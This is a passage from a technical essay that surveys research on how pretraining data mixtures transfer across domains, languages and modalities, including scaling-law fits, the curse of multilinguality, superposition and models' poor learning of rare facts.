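| Code | +0.47 | +0.19 | +0.88 |
| Questions and answers | +0.05 | −0.02 | +0.14 |
| Science | −0.08 | −0.01 | −0.22 |
| Web | −0.45 | −0.23 | −0.09 |
| Encyclopedias | −0.69 | +0.24 | −0.10 |
| Books | −0.90 | −0.67 | −0.32 |

Books and encyclopedias slow progress on programming, which the team describes as interference. Mathematics has a larger coefficient than code on two programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP, so it appears to help with programming more than code does. Some of this may be code helping with code, because the team counted AlgebraicStack, a collection of mathematical code, as mathematics. Mathematics also makes up at most a few per cent of the data in these models, which makes its effect hard to estimate.

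In models trained on variants of one dataset, the data exponent on HumanEval was 0.45 with the full dataset and 0.18 when code was left out. At those rates, halving the data term takes about 4.7 times as much data with code in the mixture and about 47 times as much without it.

The difference is huge, but code is the home domain for a programming test, so the result mainly shows how slowly a model learns to program from text about other things. Brandfonbrener and colleagues similarly found that models already very good at English hardly improved any further at code.

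The exponents are also uncertain. Larger models had usually been trained on more data, so it is hard to separate the effects of data and size. Across all 52 models, the data exponent could vary tenfold with almost no change in how well the law fitted. The ordering is more certain, since models trained with code and mathematics did better on HumanEval at every size than models trained without them.

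Shukor and colleagues also tried letting the exponents depend on the mixture, and found no significant improvement. For language models, the average prediction error fell from 1.30 to 1.21 per cent. The two results may be compatible, because Shukor and colleagues kept every domain above a minimum share when they fitted their laws, so none of the models they used was trained without code. They also measured loss on general datasets, where removing one domain matters less than on a programming test.

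Theory allows for both outcomes. *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* (2026) analyses regression, a much simpler kind of learning, with two datasets of sizes n and n₂. If the patterns in both weaken at the same rate, the error falls roughly as a fixed power of n + n₂. Adding a second dataset of equal size then helps about as much as doubling the first, but the exponent in n improves only if the second dataset grows disproportionately fast, for example as the square of the first. If the patterns weaken at different rates, the exponent can sometimes improve even when the second dataset grows more slowly.

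### Bonus tokens from pairs of domains

The second law of Hamidieh and colleagues tests for synergy between domains. It replaces D in the data term with an effective amount of data:

effective data = D × s₁₂^((γ₁ + γ₂)σ₁₂) × s₁₃^((γ₁ + γ₃)σ₁₃) × …

Each pair of domains has one factor, so eight domains have 28. For the first pair, s₁₂ is roughly the number of tokens in the scarcer domain, plus one. If either domain is missing, s₁₂ is 1 and the pair has no effect. The coefficient σ₁₂ measures how strongly the two domains interact and is the same for every benchmark. The γ's adjust it to each benchmark, so a pair has little effect on a benchmark that neither domain affects. When (γ₁ + γ₂)σ₁₂ is positive, the two domains together act like extra tokens, and when it's negative, they act like a smaller dataset.

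The strongest positive interactions were between code and science (σ = 2.55) and between code and mathematics (2.40). Question-and-answer sites and web pages also interacted positively (2.39). The clearest negative interaction was between mathematics and books. Hamidieh and colleagues suggest that these two domains share so little structure that tokens from one dilute the other.

The size of these coefficients is hard to interpret. If γ₁ + γ₂ were only 0.1 for code and mathematics, and the scarcer of the two had a billion tokens, the formula would multiply the effective data by about 145, which is implausible as a literal count of tokens. The coefficients also don't translate directly into loss, because the team converted each benchmark's results to a scale based on the models' ranking before fitting. They are better evidence of which pairs interact, and in which direction, than of how large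 the effect is.

The team found that similarity in meaning between documents from different domains didn't predict synergy. Code had a similarity of 0.31 with both science and mathematics. Web pages and books were more alike, at 0.50, but showed no synergy. This fits the earlier finding that texts close in meaning needn't have similar effects on a model.

The argument's fourth step depends more on how many pairs are positive than on how strong the best one is. In the estimates, a few pairs are strongly positive, most of them involving code, but many are negligible and some are negative.

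### How strong the evidence for synergy is

The evidence that the mixture matters is much stronger than the evidence that pairs of domains matter. Hamidieh and colleagues tested each law on models left out of the fit and measured R², the proportion of the variation between models that the law accounts for. On HumanEval, R² was 0.41 for the Chinchilla law and 0.92 for the law with separate domain effects. Adding effects for pairs of domains raised the median R² over all benchmarks only from 0.906 to 0.912, and it lowered the mean from 0.906 to 0.903 and the worst result from 0.874 to 0.866.

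The law of Ye and colleagues has no term for pairs of domains, but it reached a median of 0.910 after Hamidieh and colleagues added model size and amount of data. It did much worse on some benchmarks, with a minimum of 0.554. Still, leaving out synergy makes predictions for these models only slightly worse. These figures therefore give little evidence of synergy, though they don't rule it out.

The data also come from models that differ in many ways besides their mixtures. Two directions account for 95 per cent of the variation between the mixtures, even though there are eight domains. One is the share of code. The other separates models trained on a lot of books, science and law from those trained mostly on web pages. The book-heavy models were trained on the Pile, so an apparent effect of books could partly come from anything else those models have in common. Hamidieh and colleagues therefore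 describe their estimates as associations.

The 13 largest domain effects all kept the same sign in a refit using only models with at least 1 billion parameters. The interaction between question-and-answer sites and web pages stayed about the same, at 2.52, in an analysis of only the 30 models trained on variants of one dataset, which makes it less likely that this interaction comes from differences between model families.

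For code and mathematics, the cleanest test would compare four models: one trained with both domains, one with code but not mathematics, one with mathematics but not code, and one with neither. The dataset's variants include the full mixture, one without code, and one without either domain, but none that keeps code and removes mathematics. Researchers therefore can't compare how much mathematics adds with and without code. The estimate for this pair depends instead on comparisons between different families of models and on the law having the right form.

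Hamidieh and colleagues trained new models to test their predictions, but they chose the mixtures using only the separate effects of each domain. For each benchmark, they trained one model on the mixture that the law predicted would be best and one on the mixture it predicted would be worst. For HumanEval, the predicted best mixture was half mathematics and 40 per cent code, and the predicted worst was half books and 40 per cent encyclopedias. They trained a third model on a balanced mixture, with equal shares of all seven domains. The table gives the loss on correct answers (lower is better) in bits per byte, a measure that doesn't depend on how a model divides text into tokens.

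| Model and benchmark | Balanced | Predicted best | Predicted worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million parameters, HumanEval | 1.268 | 1.110 | 1.503 |
| 30 million parameters, GSM8K | 1.818 | 1.779 | 1.935 |
| 30 million parameters, IFEval | 1.451 | 1.513 | 1.551 |
| 150 million parameters, HumanEval | 0.868 | 0.721 | 1.058 |
| 150 million parameters, GSM8K | 1.643 | 1.402 | 1.591 |
| 150 million parameters, IFEval | 1.366 | 1.324 | 1.365 |

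The predicted best mixture beat the predicted worst one in all six comparisons. This is unsurprising for HumanEval, since few people would expect books and encyclopedias to teach programming better than code and mathematics. Comparisons with the balanced mixture are less favourable to the predictions. At 30 million parameters, the mixture predicted to be best for IFEval did worse than the balanced one. At 150 million, the mixture predicted to be worst for GSM8K did better than the balanced one, even though it contained only a seventh as much mathematics. The mixture predicted to be worst for IFEval also beat the balanced one at that size, but by only 0.001.

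None of these runs tests synergy between pairs of domains. The first HumanEval mixture contains both code and mathematics, but the team didn't train matching models with only one of them, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from combining them. The models are also tiny by current standards. Lower loss on correct answers doesn't guarantee that a model can produce them, since more than half of the 52 open models solved no HumanEval problems.

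A more controlled experiment suggests that some kinds of data work better together. In one task from *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026), a model has to follow a chain of relationships between people, for example to find the employer of someone's sister's neighbour. Some of the training data stated single facts, and the rest gave examples of following a chain. The researchers left some of the facts out of the chain examples, then tested the models on chains that required at least one of the omitted facts. Mixtures of the two kinds of data beat either kind alone in every setting shown.

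A mixture of two sources can beat either source alone without any synergy. Suppose the benefit from each source grows as the square root of the amount. A hundred units of one source then give a benefit of 10, while 50 units of each give 7.1 + 7.1 = 14.1, because returns diminish. Diminishing returns could also explain why reasoning scores peaked at 25 per cent code. The relationship task is better evidence of synergy, because the single facts give no practice in following a chain and the chain examples leave out facts that the test requires. But both kinds of data describe the same people and supply different parts of the same task, so the result offers little support for synergy between domains as distant as tax law and Swahili.

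## Many languages and media in one model: the limit set by model size

Human languages provide a natural experiment on transfer because they share a lot of grammar and can express the same meanings, but use different words and have very different amounts of text. In MADLAD-400, a public web dataset covering more than 400 languages, English has 2.8 trillion distinct tokens, Hindi has 7.9 billion and Swahili has 770 million. If data from any domain improves a model in every other domain, training on the English text should make a model much better at Swahili, and training on the Swahili text should make it at least a little better at English.

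### The curse of multilinguality

The first large tests found gains for some languages and losses for others. In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019), Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues trained models to fill in missing words in 7 to 100 languages, then tested whether the models could tell if one sentence follows from another. Going from 7 languages to 15 improved the results, especially in Swahili and Urdu, which had little text. Beyond 15, accuracy fell in all the languages. It was 71.8 per cent with 7 languages and 67.7 per cent with 100.

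Conneau and colleagues called this the curse of multilinguality. They argued that a model of fixed size has less capacity for each language as the number of languages grows, and that beyond some point this loss outweighs the gains from transfer. To test this, they widened the networks as they added languages. With the extra width, a 30-language model matched the 7-language one, but a 100-language model still lagged behind. They attributed the remaining gap to the vocabulary, which stayed at 150,000 tokens regardless of the number of languages.

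*When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2023) repeated the test with over 10,000 small models and 252 languages. Adding text in similar languages improved performance in languages with little data, but the benefit shrank as the models approached their capacity limits. For languages with plenty of data, adding other languages consistently made performance worse.

### Which languages help which

*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study so far. It covers 774 training experiments on models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters, with over 400 languages for training and 48 for evaluation. One aim was to measure transfer between every pair of 38 languages.

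The score for a pair of languages compares two models with 2 billion parameters each. One trains on 42 billion tokens of the target language, say French. The other trains on equal parts French and a second language until it reaches the same loss on French. If the second language has no effect, this takes 84 billion tokens, half of them French, and the score is zero. The score is 2 minus the ratio of the bilingual model's training tokens to 42 billion, so a model that needs 63 billion tokens scores 0.5 and one that needs 105 billion scores −0.5.

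The average score was −0.23 for pairs of languages that share a script and −0.39 for other pairs. Taken at face value, these averages mean that the bilingual model needs about 94 or 100 billion tokens, respectively, instead of 84. The transfer rate t is then about −0.10 or −0.16, which is the value of a token of the second language measured in tokens of the target language. The conversion is approximate because the published matrix contains normalised scores. Still, for models of this size, even the moderate reading of the argument, that domains help each other on average, looks false for languages.

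Some languages helped each other more than the averages suggest. Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese did, as did Swedish and Norwegian. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main comparison, followed by French with 16. Urdu and Pashto had markedly negative scores with every other language. A shared script mattered more than a shared language family, which suggests that much of the transfer comes from words and word fragments that are spelled the same, and less from deeper similarities in grammar.

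How much one language helped another also barely predicted how much the second helped the first. Across all pairs, the correlation was −0.11. French and Spanish had similar effects on each other, as did Russian and Ukrainian, but Chinese and Farsi did not.

Most of these scores are estimates. Longpre and colleagues trained bilingual models only for pairs among ten languages, all of which have at least a moderate amount of text. For the other pairs, they took a model already trained on many languages, continued its training on one language, and recorded how its loss on the others changed. They then trained a second program to predict the bilingual scores from those changes. In tests on pairs with known scores, its predictions accounted for 85 per cent of the variation, but none of those pairs included a language as rare as Pashto.

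### The price of adding languages

A pair score combines two effects, since a second language may teach the model something useful while also taking up room. Longpre and colleagues separated the two by adding the number of languages, K, to the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A·K^φ/N^a + B·K^ψ/D^b

Here D is the number of tokens in each language, so the total grows with K. A positive φ means that the model must be larger to handle more languages, and a negative ψ means that it needs less data from each language as others are added. The team found φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04 using mixtures of up to 50 languages in equal shares. So training on one language helps somewhat with the others, but each added language also takes up some of the model's capacity.

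We can also use the fit to check the earlier arithmetic, in which every foreign token was worth a constant 0.1 home tokens. The published results imply that effective data per language grows as about K^0.27. The table shows the result for a model of fixed size when each new language adds D tokens of its own.

| Languages | Model term, compared with one language | Effective data per language | Average transfer rate this implies |
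|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | D | – |
| 2 | 108% | 1.2D | 0.21 |
| 10 | 129% | 1.9D | 0.10 |
| 50 | 154% | 2.9D | 0.04 |

With ten languages, the implied rate happens to be almost exactly the 0.1 of the earlier example. With 50 it falls to 0.04, because each new language adds less than the one before. Total effective data across the languages grows as about K^1.27, which is faster than linearly but far slower than the K² that a constant rate would give. Meanwhile, the part of the loss due to limited model size has risen by half. A language loses overall when this model-size term is larger than the data term, as in a small model with plenty of data, and gains when it is smaller, as in a large model with little data.

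A developer can avoid the loss by enlarging the model. Longpre and colleagues calculate that serving four times as many languages, without performing worse in any of them, requires a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as many tokens in total, which is about 32 per cent fewer tokens per language. Training compute is roughly proportional to model size times tokens, so it rises about 3.8-fold. Four separate models, each covering a quarter of the languages, would need four times as much compute as the original model, so transfer between languages saves only about 4 per cent. The saving in parameters is much larger, since one model of size 1.4 replaces four of size 1, but sharing a network doesn't mean that the model learns more.

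The formula assumes that each language gets an equal share of the training data, and it ignores repetition. This is unrealistic for a language like Swahili, whose 770 million tokens would have to be repeated many times to match the amount of French.

In another experiment, Longpre and colleagues compared training a model from scratch on one language with starting from a model already trained on a trillion tokens in 420 languages. The multilingual start was better at first, but the model trained from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion further tokens, depending on the language. Multilingual training therefore made up for missing data in the target language only when that data was fairly scarce.

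### When the curse doesn't appear

Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, found no significant curse of multilinguality in models of 1.1 and 3 billion parameters. In one test, they trained 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, 40 per cent of them English, and raised the number of other languages from 25 to 400. The loss on English was 2.678 with 25 other languages and with 400.

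This conflicts with *ATLAS* less than it seems to. Foroutan and colleagues added languages in order of how common they are and gave each its natural share of the text, so the last few hundred languages made up very little of the training data. When they gave rare languages larger shares, the loss on English rose from 2.675 to 2.707. Longpre and colleagues gave every language an equal share, which strains the model's capacity much more. Foroutan and colleagues conclude that the problem comes from limited capacity and noisy data in rare languages, not the number of languages itself.

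Another of their experiments is harder to reconcile with the argument about shared structure. They gave 1.1-billion-parameter models 90 billion tokens in languages other than English, then added English until it made up 60 per cent of the data, or about 135 billion tokens. The models got no worse at the other languages, but they didn't get noticeably better either. *ATLAS* found English to be the most helpful partner language, yet the transfer rate from it was apparently close to zero when the other languages already had plenty of their own text.

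Foroutan and colleagues also compared the effects of adding English or Russian when training a model on Slavic languages. The two were about equally useful when they made up less than 60 per cent of the data, but Russian was slightly better at 60 per cent or more. A mixture of both worked best. Similarity between languages seems to matter most when a language has very little text of its own.

### Can a language's own share predict its loss?

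*ATLAS* gives each pair of languages its own relationship. He, Benhaim and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, proposed something much simpler. They sorted 23 languages into five families and trained over 100 models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. In their law, the loss on a family depends on model size, total data and that family's own share of the data, p:

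L = (E + A/N^a + B/D^b) × p^(−γ)

The other families don't appear. With the fitted values of γ, doubling a family's share lowers its loss by about 5 per cent for Germanic languages and 9 per cent for Indic ones.

To test the idea, He and colleagues held the share of Romance languages in the training data at 20 or 50 per cent and varied how much of the rest was Germanic or Slavic. The loss on Romance languages hardly changed. They then split the Indic languages between two groups, and the loss on one group fell as the share of the other rose. They concluded that transfer happens mostly within language families.

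The Romance experiment shows that Germanic and Slavic text have about the same effect on Romance languages, but it doesn't show whether that effect is positive, negative or zero. Suppose that every foreign token is worth t Romance tokens, whichever family it comes from. Romance languages then have effective data of pD + t(1 − p)D, which depends only on the total, D, and their own share, p. Replacing Germanic text with Slavic text therefore doesn't change it, whether t is 0, 0.1 or −0.1. The same problem came up with mixtures of code and prose.

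That largely explains how both laws can fit their data. Grouping languages into families puts the strongest transfer, such as between Spanish and Catalan, within a single domain. It also averages over the differences between individual language pairs, so the remaining transfer between families may be nearly uniform.

For individual languages, the simpler law, from He and colleagues, works less well. Longpre and colleagues compared it with the *ATLAS* law by measuring R² on data left out of the fit. On unseen mixtures, He's law scored 0.70. A version of the *ATLAS* law that lumped all foreign languages together scored 0.66, and a version with separate transfer rates for three of them scored 0.82, so most of the improvement came from distinguishing the languages in the mixture. On the largest models, He's law scored −0.65, which is worse than always guessing the average, while *ATLAS* scored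 0.89. One reason may be that He's law multiplies even the floor, E, by the penalty for a small share. A Romance share of 10 per cent would then leave the loss 20 per cent higher even with an unlimited model and unlimited data. The comparison is also a little unfair, because He and colleagues designed their law for whole language families.

*ShapleyLaw* (2026) objects that transfer also crosses family boundaries. It compares two models with 684 million parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens but with a different mixture of Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The three languages belong to different families, but the models' losses on Chinese differed significantly. Chinese and Japanese share many written characters, so this result would fit the importance of script in *ATLAS*.

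### Speech, images and code

Languages are at least all text. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, tried combinations that have less in common. They converted images and speech into tokens, so that one network could learn to predict them along with text, code and written descriptions of molecules. They ran over 250 experiments, most of them on models of 8 million to 6.7 billion parameters, and fitted this law to models trained on equal parts of two kinds of data:

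L = ½[L(N, D₁) + L(N, D₂)] − C + A/N^a + B/(D₁ + D₂)^b

The part in brackets adds the losses of two models, each of size N and trained on only one kind of data. C is the most that the two kinds of data can help each other. The last two terms measure how much the two kinds compete when the model or the dataset is too small. If C is larger than the sum of these two terms, the joint model beats the average of the separate ones, which the team calls synergy. If C is smaller, the two kinds of data compete. The "competition barrier" is the point where C equals the sum.

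For speech and text, the law predicted that reaching the barrier with the least compute would take a model with 28.35 billion parameters trained on 45.12 billion tokens. The team tested this by training a 30-billion-parameter model, more than four times as large as any used in the fit, on about 50 billion tokens. It crossed the barrier and predicted speech and text better, on average, than the separate models did.

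This is one of the few cases where a law of this kind predicted a change from interference to synergy before anyone had observed it. But the evidence comes from one pair and one large run, and an average can improve while one of its two parts gets worse. The form of the law also guarantees that synergy will eventually exceed competition whenever C is above zero, because the competition terms shrink towards zero and C doesn't. The experiments can therefore locate the barrier for a given pair, but the claim that every pair with something in common has one is an assumption.

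The model size needed to cross the barrier depends heavily on how much the two domains share. With unlimited data and a = 0.3, the barrier lies at N = (A/C)^(1/0.3), so halving C makes the required model about ten times as large. Two domains with a tenth as much in common as speech and text would need a model over 2,000 times as large, if A stayed the same. For a pair like tax law and Swahili, the barrier could exist but require a model far too large to train.

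Later work has extended the law more than it has tested the crossover. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a 2025 project, led by Shukor, that trained 457 models on images and text. Designs that process both in one network from the start did better at small sizes, but the designs differed little at larger sizes. The paper takes this as a hint of a synergy threshold, though the result compares designs rather than joint and separate training. The paper also points out that several earlier experiments added plain text to a set of captioned images. This both lowers the share of captioned images in the data and increases the total amount of data, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated.

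*Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (2026) drops the assumption that two kinds of data help each other equally. Its law has a separate coefficient for the effect of each kind on the other, allows for unequal shares and repeated data, and draws on experiments with three kinds of data at once. The paper reports that versions without these additions predicted new results less well. This agrees with *ATLAS*, which found that languages don't help each other equally either.

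### Why wider models suffer less interference

Inside a language model, each token becomes a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the model's width. A feature, such as "this word is a Swahili verb", corresponds to a direction in the space those numbers describe. Three dimensions have room for only three directions at right angles to each other, so a fourth has to overlap with at least one of them. When the fourth feature is active, it produces a faint false signal for any feature it overlaps with. Models have far more features than dimensions, so their features overlap in this way, which researchers call superposition.

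In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied how a network's width affects its loss when it represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The squared overlap between two random directions in m dimensions averages 1/m, so doubling the number of dimensions halves it. The researchers trained small networks to compress 1,000 features into 10 to 100 dimensions and then reconstruct them. When they discouraged superposition, the networks kept the most common features and dropped the rest. When they encouraged it, the networks represented far more features, though imperfectly, and the loss fell roughly in proportion to 1/m for many different distributions of feature frequency.

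Four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width, and the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as m^−0.91. Liu and colleagues estimate that the number of parameters grows as m^2.52 in the models behind the Chinchilla law, so halving the overlap takes nearly six times as many parameters.

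Liu and colleagues' account suggests how languages could interfere with each other even when what the model learns from them doesn't conflict. Adding Swahili adds features to the same space, and each one could cause false signals for English. Features that both languages use take up space only once. However, the study didn't look at separate domains, and it used tokens as a stand-in for features.

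Overcrowding can't be the whole explanation, because the number of directions a model can hold grows exponentially with its width if it can tolerate a small fixed amount of overlap. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that a model's representations could stay equally good in every language if their capacity grew only with the logarithm of the number of languages. At that rate, going from 10 languages to 100 would only double the capacity needed. The same paper nevertheless reports the curse in real models, where its strength depended on data, computing power and the method of evaluation. Training may be unable to find an arrangement that avoids interference, even if one exists.

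### What small models don't learn

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) explain one way in which training can fail. Their explanation starts from the scaling laws, in which part of the loss depends on model size and cannot be reduced by adding data. By the original Chinchilla fit, that part is 0.35 for a model with 1 billion parameters. The Chinchilla model's total reducible loss is about 0.25, so the smaller model could never match it. A model would need at least about 2.9 billion parameters to do so. This is an extrapolation, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that power laws need not hold with unlimited data.

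To find out what the smaller model fails to learn, they analysed a simple network that learns 32 tasks at once. They proved that the best network with room for N features learns the N with the highest utility, which is a feature's importance to its task multiplied by the task's share of the data. Suppose one task makes up 95 per cent of the data and another 5 per cent, and each task's features have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's first four features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06. The rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.05, so the best network with room for four features learns none of the rare task's features. More data in the same proportions doesn't change the ranking.

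The small network could learn the rare task if it trained on that task alone. In the mixture, it starts to learn from each example of the rare task, but updates from the common task then overwrite what it learned. A wider network has already learned most of what the common task requires, so those updates are weaker, and the features it learned for the rare task last until the next example of that task.

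Huang and colleagues looked for the same effect in language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 210 billion tokens. They mixed in two invented tasks, comparison and modular addition on arbitrary tokens, at rates from about 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies than smaller ones. The team also measured how far ordinary text pushed the relevant parts of the network along the direction that mattered for the comparison task. On a scale where zero means no interference, the average was about 0.10 for a model with 20 million parameters and almost exactly zero for one with 1 billion.

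The researchers didn't test larger models or models trained for unusually long, and they consider their explanation one of several that may all be partly right. They add that training a model on a task more often may be cheaper than enlarging the model. The limit therefore applies to a given mixture of data, and making up the shortfall takes either a larger model or a mixture with a larger share of the task's own data.

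Their invented tasks had no features in common, so the theory describes competition between tasks but not synergy. A feature that many domains use would rank higher under the same ranking, because its utility would be summed across them. When a model is too small to learn every feature, adding domains should therefore strengthen the features they share and push out those specific to the less common domains.

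The argument's third step, that data for any domain improves the model in every domain, therefore holds only if capacity grows with the number of domains, and even that may not be enough. When Longpre and colleagues increased model size, pairs of languages that already helped each other did so slightly more, and pairs that interfered did so less. For example, learning English harmed a larger model's Chinese less, but did not improve it.

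## Where the argument breaks down: narrow and rare domains

Models remain weakest on the facts, concepts and kinds of text that rarely appear in their training data. The OpenAI experiments with English and Python showed that transfer effectively multiplies a domain's data most when that data is scarce, but a large multiple of very little data may still be too little for rare domains to catch up with common ones.

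### Shared loss and private loss

We can split the part of a domain's loss that more data could remove, which is the data term in the Chinchilla law. The shared part comes from patterns that also occur elsewhere, such as grammar or nested conditions, and it falls as the total amount of training data grows. The private part comes from patterns that occur only in that domain, such as the income thresholds in one country's tax code, and only the domain's own data can reduce it. This gives

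data term = s × B/D^b + (1 − s) × B/H^b

D is the total number of training tokens, H is the number from the domain, and s is the fraction of the domain's structure that it shares with the rest. The table uses the original Chinchilla values, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28, and a training set of 10 trillion tokens.

| Tokens from the domain | Structure shared | Data term with the domain's own data alone | Data term with all the data | Private part of that |
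|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 90% | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 10 million | 90% | 4.50 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 10 million | 99% | 4.50 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 1 trillion | 50% | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.09 |

If a domain shares 90 per cent of its structure with other domains but makes up only a millionth of the data, training on everything else cuts its data term from 4.50 to 0.54. That is the same reduction it would get from about 2,000 times as much data of its own. For a domain with 1 trillion tokens and the same shared fraction, the multiple is only about 7. The rare domain's data term is still five times as large as the bigger domain's, and 84 per cent of it comes from structure the rare domain doesn't share.

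More general data would do little about that. Another 90 trillion tokens from other domains would lower the rare domain's data term by 7.5 per cent, and an unlimited amount would lower it by 16 per cent, whereas another 90 million tokens from the domain itself would lower it by 40 per cent. If the model has already trained on everything ever written in the domain, the only way left to reduce the private part is to train on the same text again.

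A domain has to be both rare and narrow to do this badly. A domain with 10 million tokens does fairly well if it shares 99 per cent of its structure with other domains, and so does one that shares only half its structure but has 1 trillion tokens.

The shared fractions in this toy model are invented, real patterns don't divide so cleanly, and the power law fails for very small samples. By the original fit, even a model of unlimited size trained on fewer than roughly 800,000 tokens would have a loss above 10.8, which is worse than giving every token the same probability. So we can't use the formula for a domain with only a few thousand tokens.

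The split has a precedent. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Held, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes a law that Rolf and colleagues proposed in 2021. It predicts a group's loss from two power-law terms, one for the group's own data and one for the total data. Barnett's transfer gap also resembles the private part of the split, because no amount of pretraining removes it.

### Facts that nothing else implies

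A model can't work out where a particular poet was born from its knowledge of grammar, geography and the usual form of a biography. It has to have seen that fact in its training data. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how a model's accuracy on such facts varies with the number of relevant training documents. For a question like "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 per cent of trivia questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and over 55 per cent when there were around 10,000.

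The counts are rough. When the researchers read a sample of 300 documents, only a third contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27 per cent contained something relevant.

Questions about obscure things might also just be harder. To check, the researchers tested how well people answered a second set of questions with the background text in front of them. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, while the models did worst on such questions.

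They also tested this more directly. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, then deleted every document relevant to a sample of questions, about 30 per cent of the dataset, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model was much less accurate on questions that had many relevant documents in the full dataset. The hundreds of gigabytes of text that remained couldn't make up for the missing documents, so the transfer rate from the rest of the web must be very low for facts like these.

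Adding more varied sources may not help much either. Kandpal and colleagues compared five datasets, including Wikipedia, the Pile and C4, and found that the same facts tended to be rare in all of them, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Larger models did better, but accuracy rose slowly with size. By extending BLOOM's trend, they estimated that a model would need over 10^18 parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. Elsewhere in the paper they suggest 10^15. Both estimates extrapolate far beyond the largest model in the data, so the thousandfold difference between them isn't surprising.

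These accuracy figures are now out of date. The models were trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, whereas current commercial models often train on tens of trillions, so current models probably answer many more of the questions. The dependence on frequency has lasted longer. *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?* (2024) reports that large models could recall unusual facts about well-known subjects and common kinds of fact about obscure ones, but even OpenAI's GPT models struggled with unusual facts about obscure subjects. *RPDR* (2026), which proposes a method for answering questions about rare subjects, still treats models' poor memory for them as a problem to solve. Because it relies on the 2022 finding, it is weaker evidence than a new measurement would be.

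Both of these later papers turn to retrieval, in which a program searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant ones to the model's prompt. When Kandpal and colleagues earlier gave models the correct paragraph from Wikipedia, accuracy was highest on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents. Keyword search, which sometimes finds the wrong paragraph, still helped most with rare facts. *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?* concludes that retrieval generally helps every model it tested when both the subject and the kind of fact are rare.

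Retrieval supplies the domain's own data when the model answers a question, so it doesn't support the argument about shared structure. It also works only if someone has written the fact down where the program can find it. It is probably less useful for skills such as proving theorems, which a model can't simply copy from a page.

### When a domain's share is too small

A model can fail to learn rare facts even after seeing them thousands of times. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), Gu, Lyu and colleagues generated biographies of invented people, choosing each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random. They trained models on a mixture of these biographies and educational web text, then asked the models to complete sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is".

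Models with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing about 320,000 people when biographies made up 25 per cent of the training data or less, and began to improve steadily only above 30 per cent. Models with 410 million parameters had 1.28 million people to learn about, and their accuracy rose from near zero when biographies made up 30 per cent of the data to about 80 per cent when they made up 40 per cent. With the share set at 20 per cent, a 70-million-parameter model had memorised almost none of the biographies even after seeing each one about 3,000 times.

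This threshold differs from the one in the quanta hypothesis, in which a fixed number of examples is enough to learn a skill. What matters here is how often a fact comes up compared with everything else the model could learn. Gu and colleagues explain this by the model's limited capacity. Suppose the part of the web loss that depends on capacity is A/M^α, where M is the capacity. One more unit of capacity for web text then lowers the web loss by about αA/M^(α+1). The same unit could instead store a fact, which lowers the overall loss in proportion to how often that fact comes up. A model that minimises its overall loss should therefore store a fact only if its frequency is above a threshold proportional to

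1/M^(α+1)

To test this, the researchers made some biographies much more common than others and trained models of several sizes. The threshold fell as model size grew, with an exponent of 1.15, fairly close to the 1.28 they had predicted from the web loss. At that rate, a model ten times as large can learn facts that appear about a fourteenth as often. They found a similar pattern in the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families of open models, though the slope varied between families. For these models, they used visits to a Wikipedia page as a proxy for how often a fact appears in training data.

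By this account, adding data from other domains can do harm. If a developer has a fixed stock of rare facts and adds more web text, the facts make up a smaller share of the data, and a small model may stop learning them. Gu and colleagues found that discarding some of the facts could help. A 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from the full set of 1.28 million biographies, but its accuracy rose to about 40 per cent when they kept a random 56 per cent of them. When they kept 62.5 per cent, accuracy was near zero. In the smaller set, each biography appeared often enough to pass the threshold for learning. Shorter wording helps for the same reason. In an experiment with real Wikipedia biographies, they added one-line summaries equal to 30 per cent of the original text, and the model learned 20 times as many facts.

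The theory assumes that the facts and the web text have no information in common, so it applies only to the private part of a domain's loss. The experiments also used unusually uniform data. A real domain contains facts and skills of many different frequencies, so a model should cross many small thresholds and appear to improve gradually. But the researchers also found a similar threshold when they taught models a skill, calculating the slope of a line between two points, and when they trained larger models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, on biographies.

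### Concepts that need exponentially more examples

Unlike birth dates, bird species resemble one another, so a model that has seen a million sparrows should need fewer pictures of a rare finch. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested how much this kind of similarity helps. They counted how often 4,029 concepts, such as goldfish, abbeys and brushing teeth, appeared in five large datasets of captioned images, then compared those counts with the performance of 34 models that classify, find or generate images.

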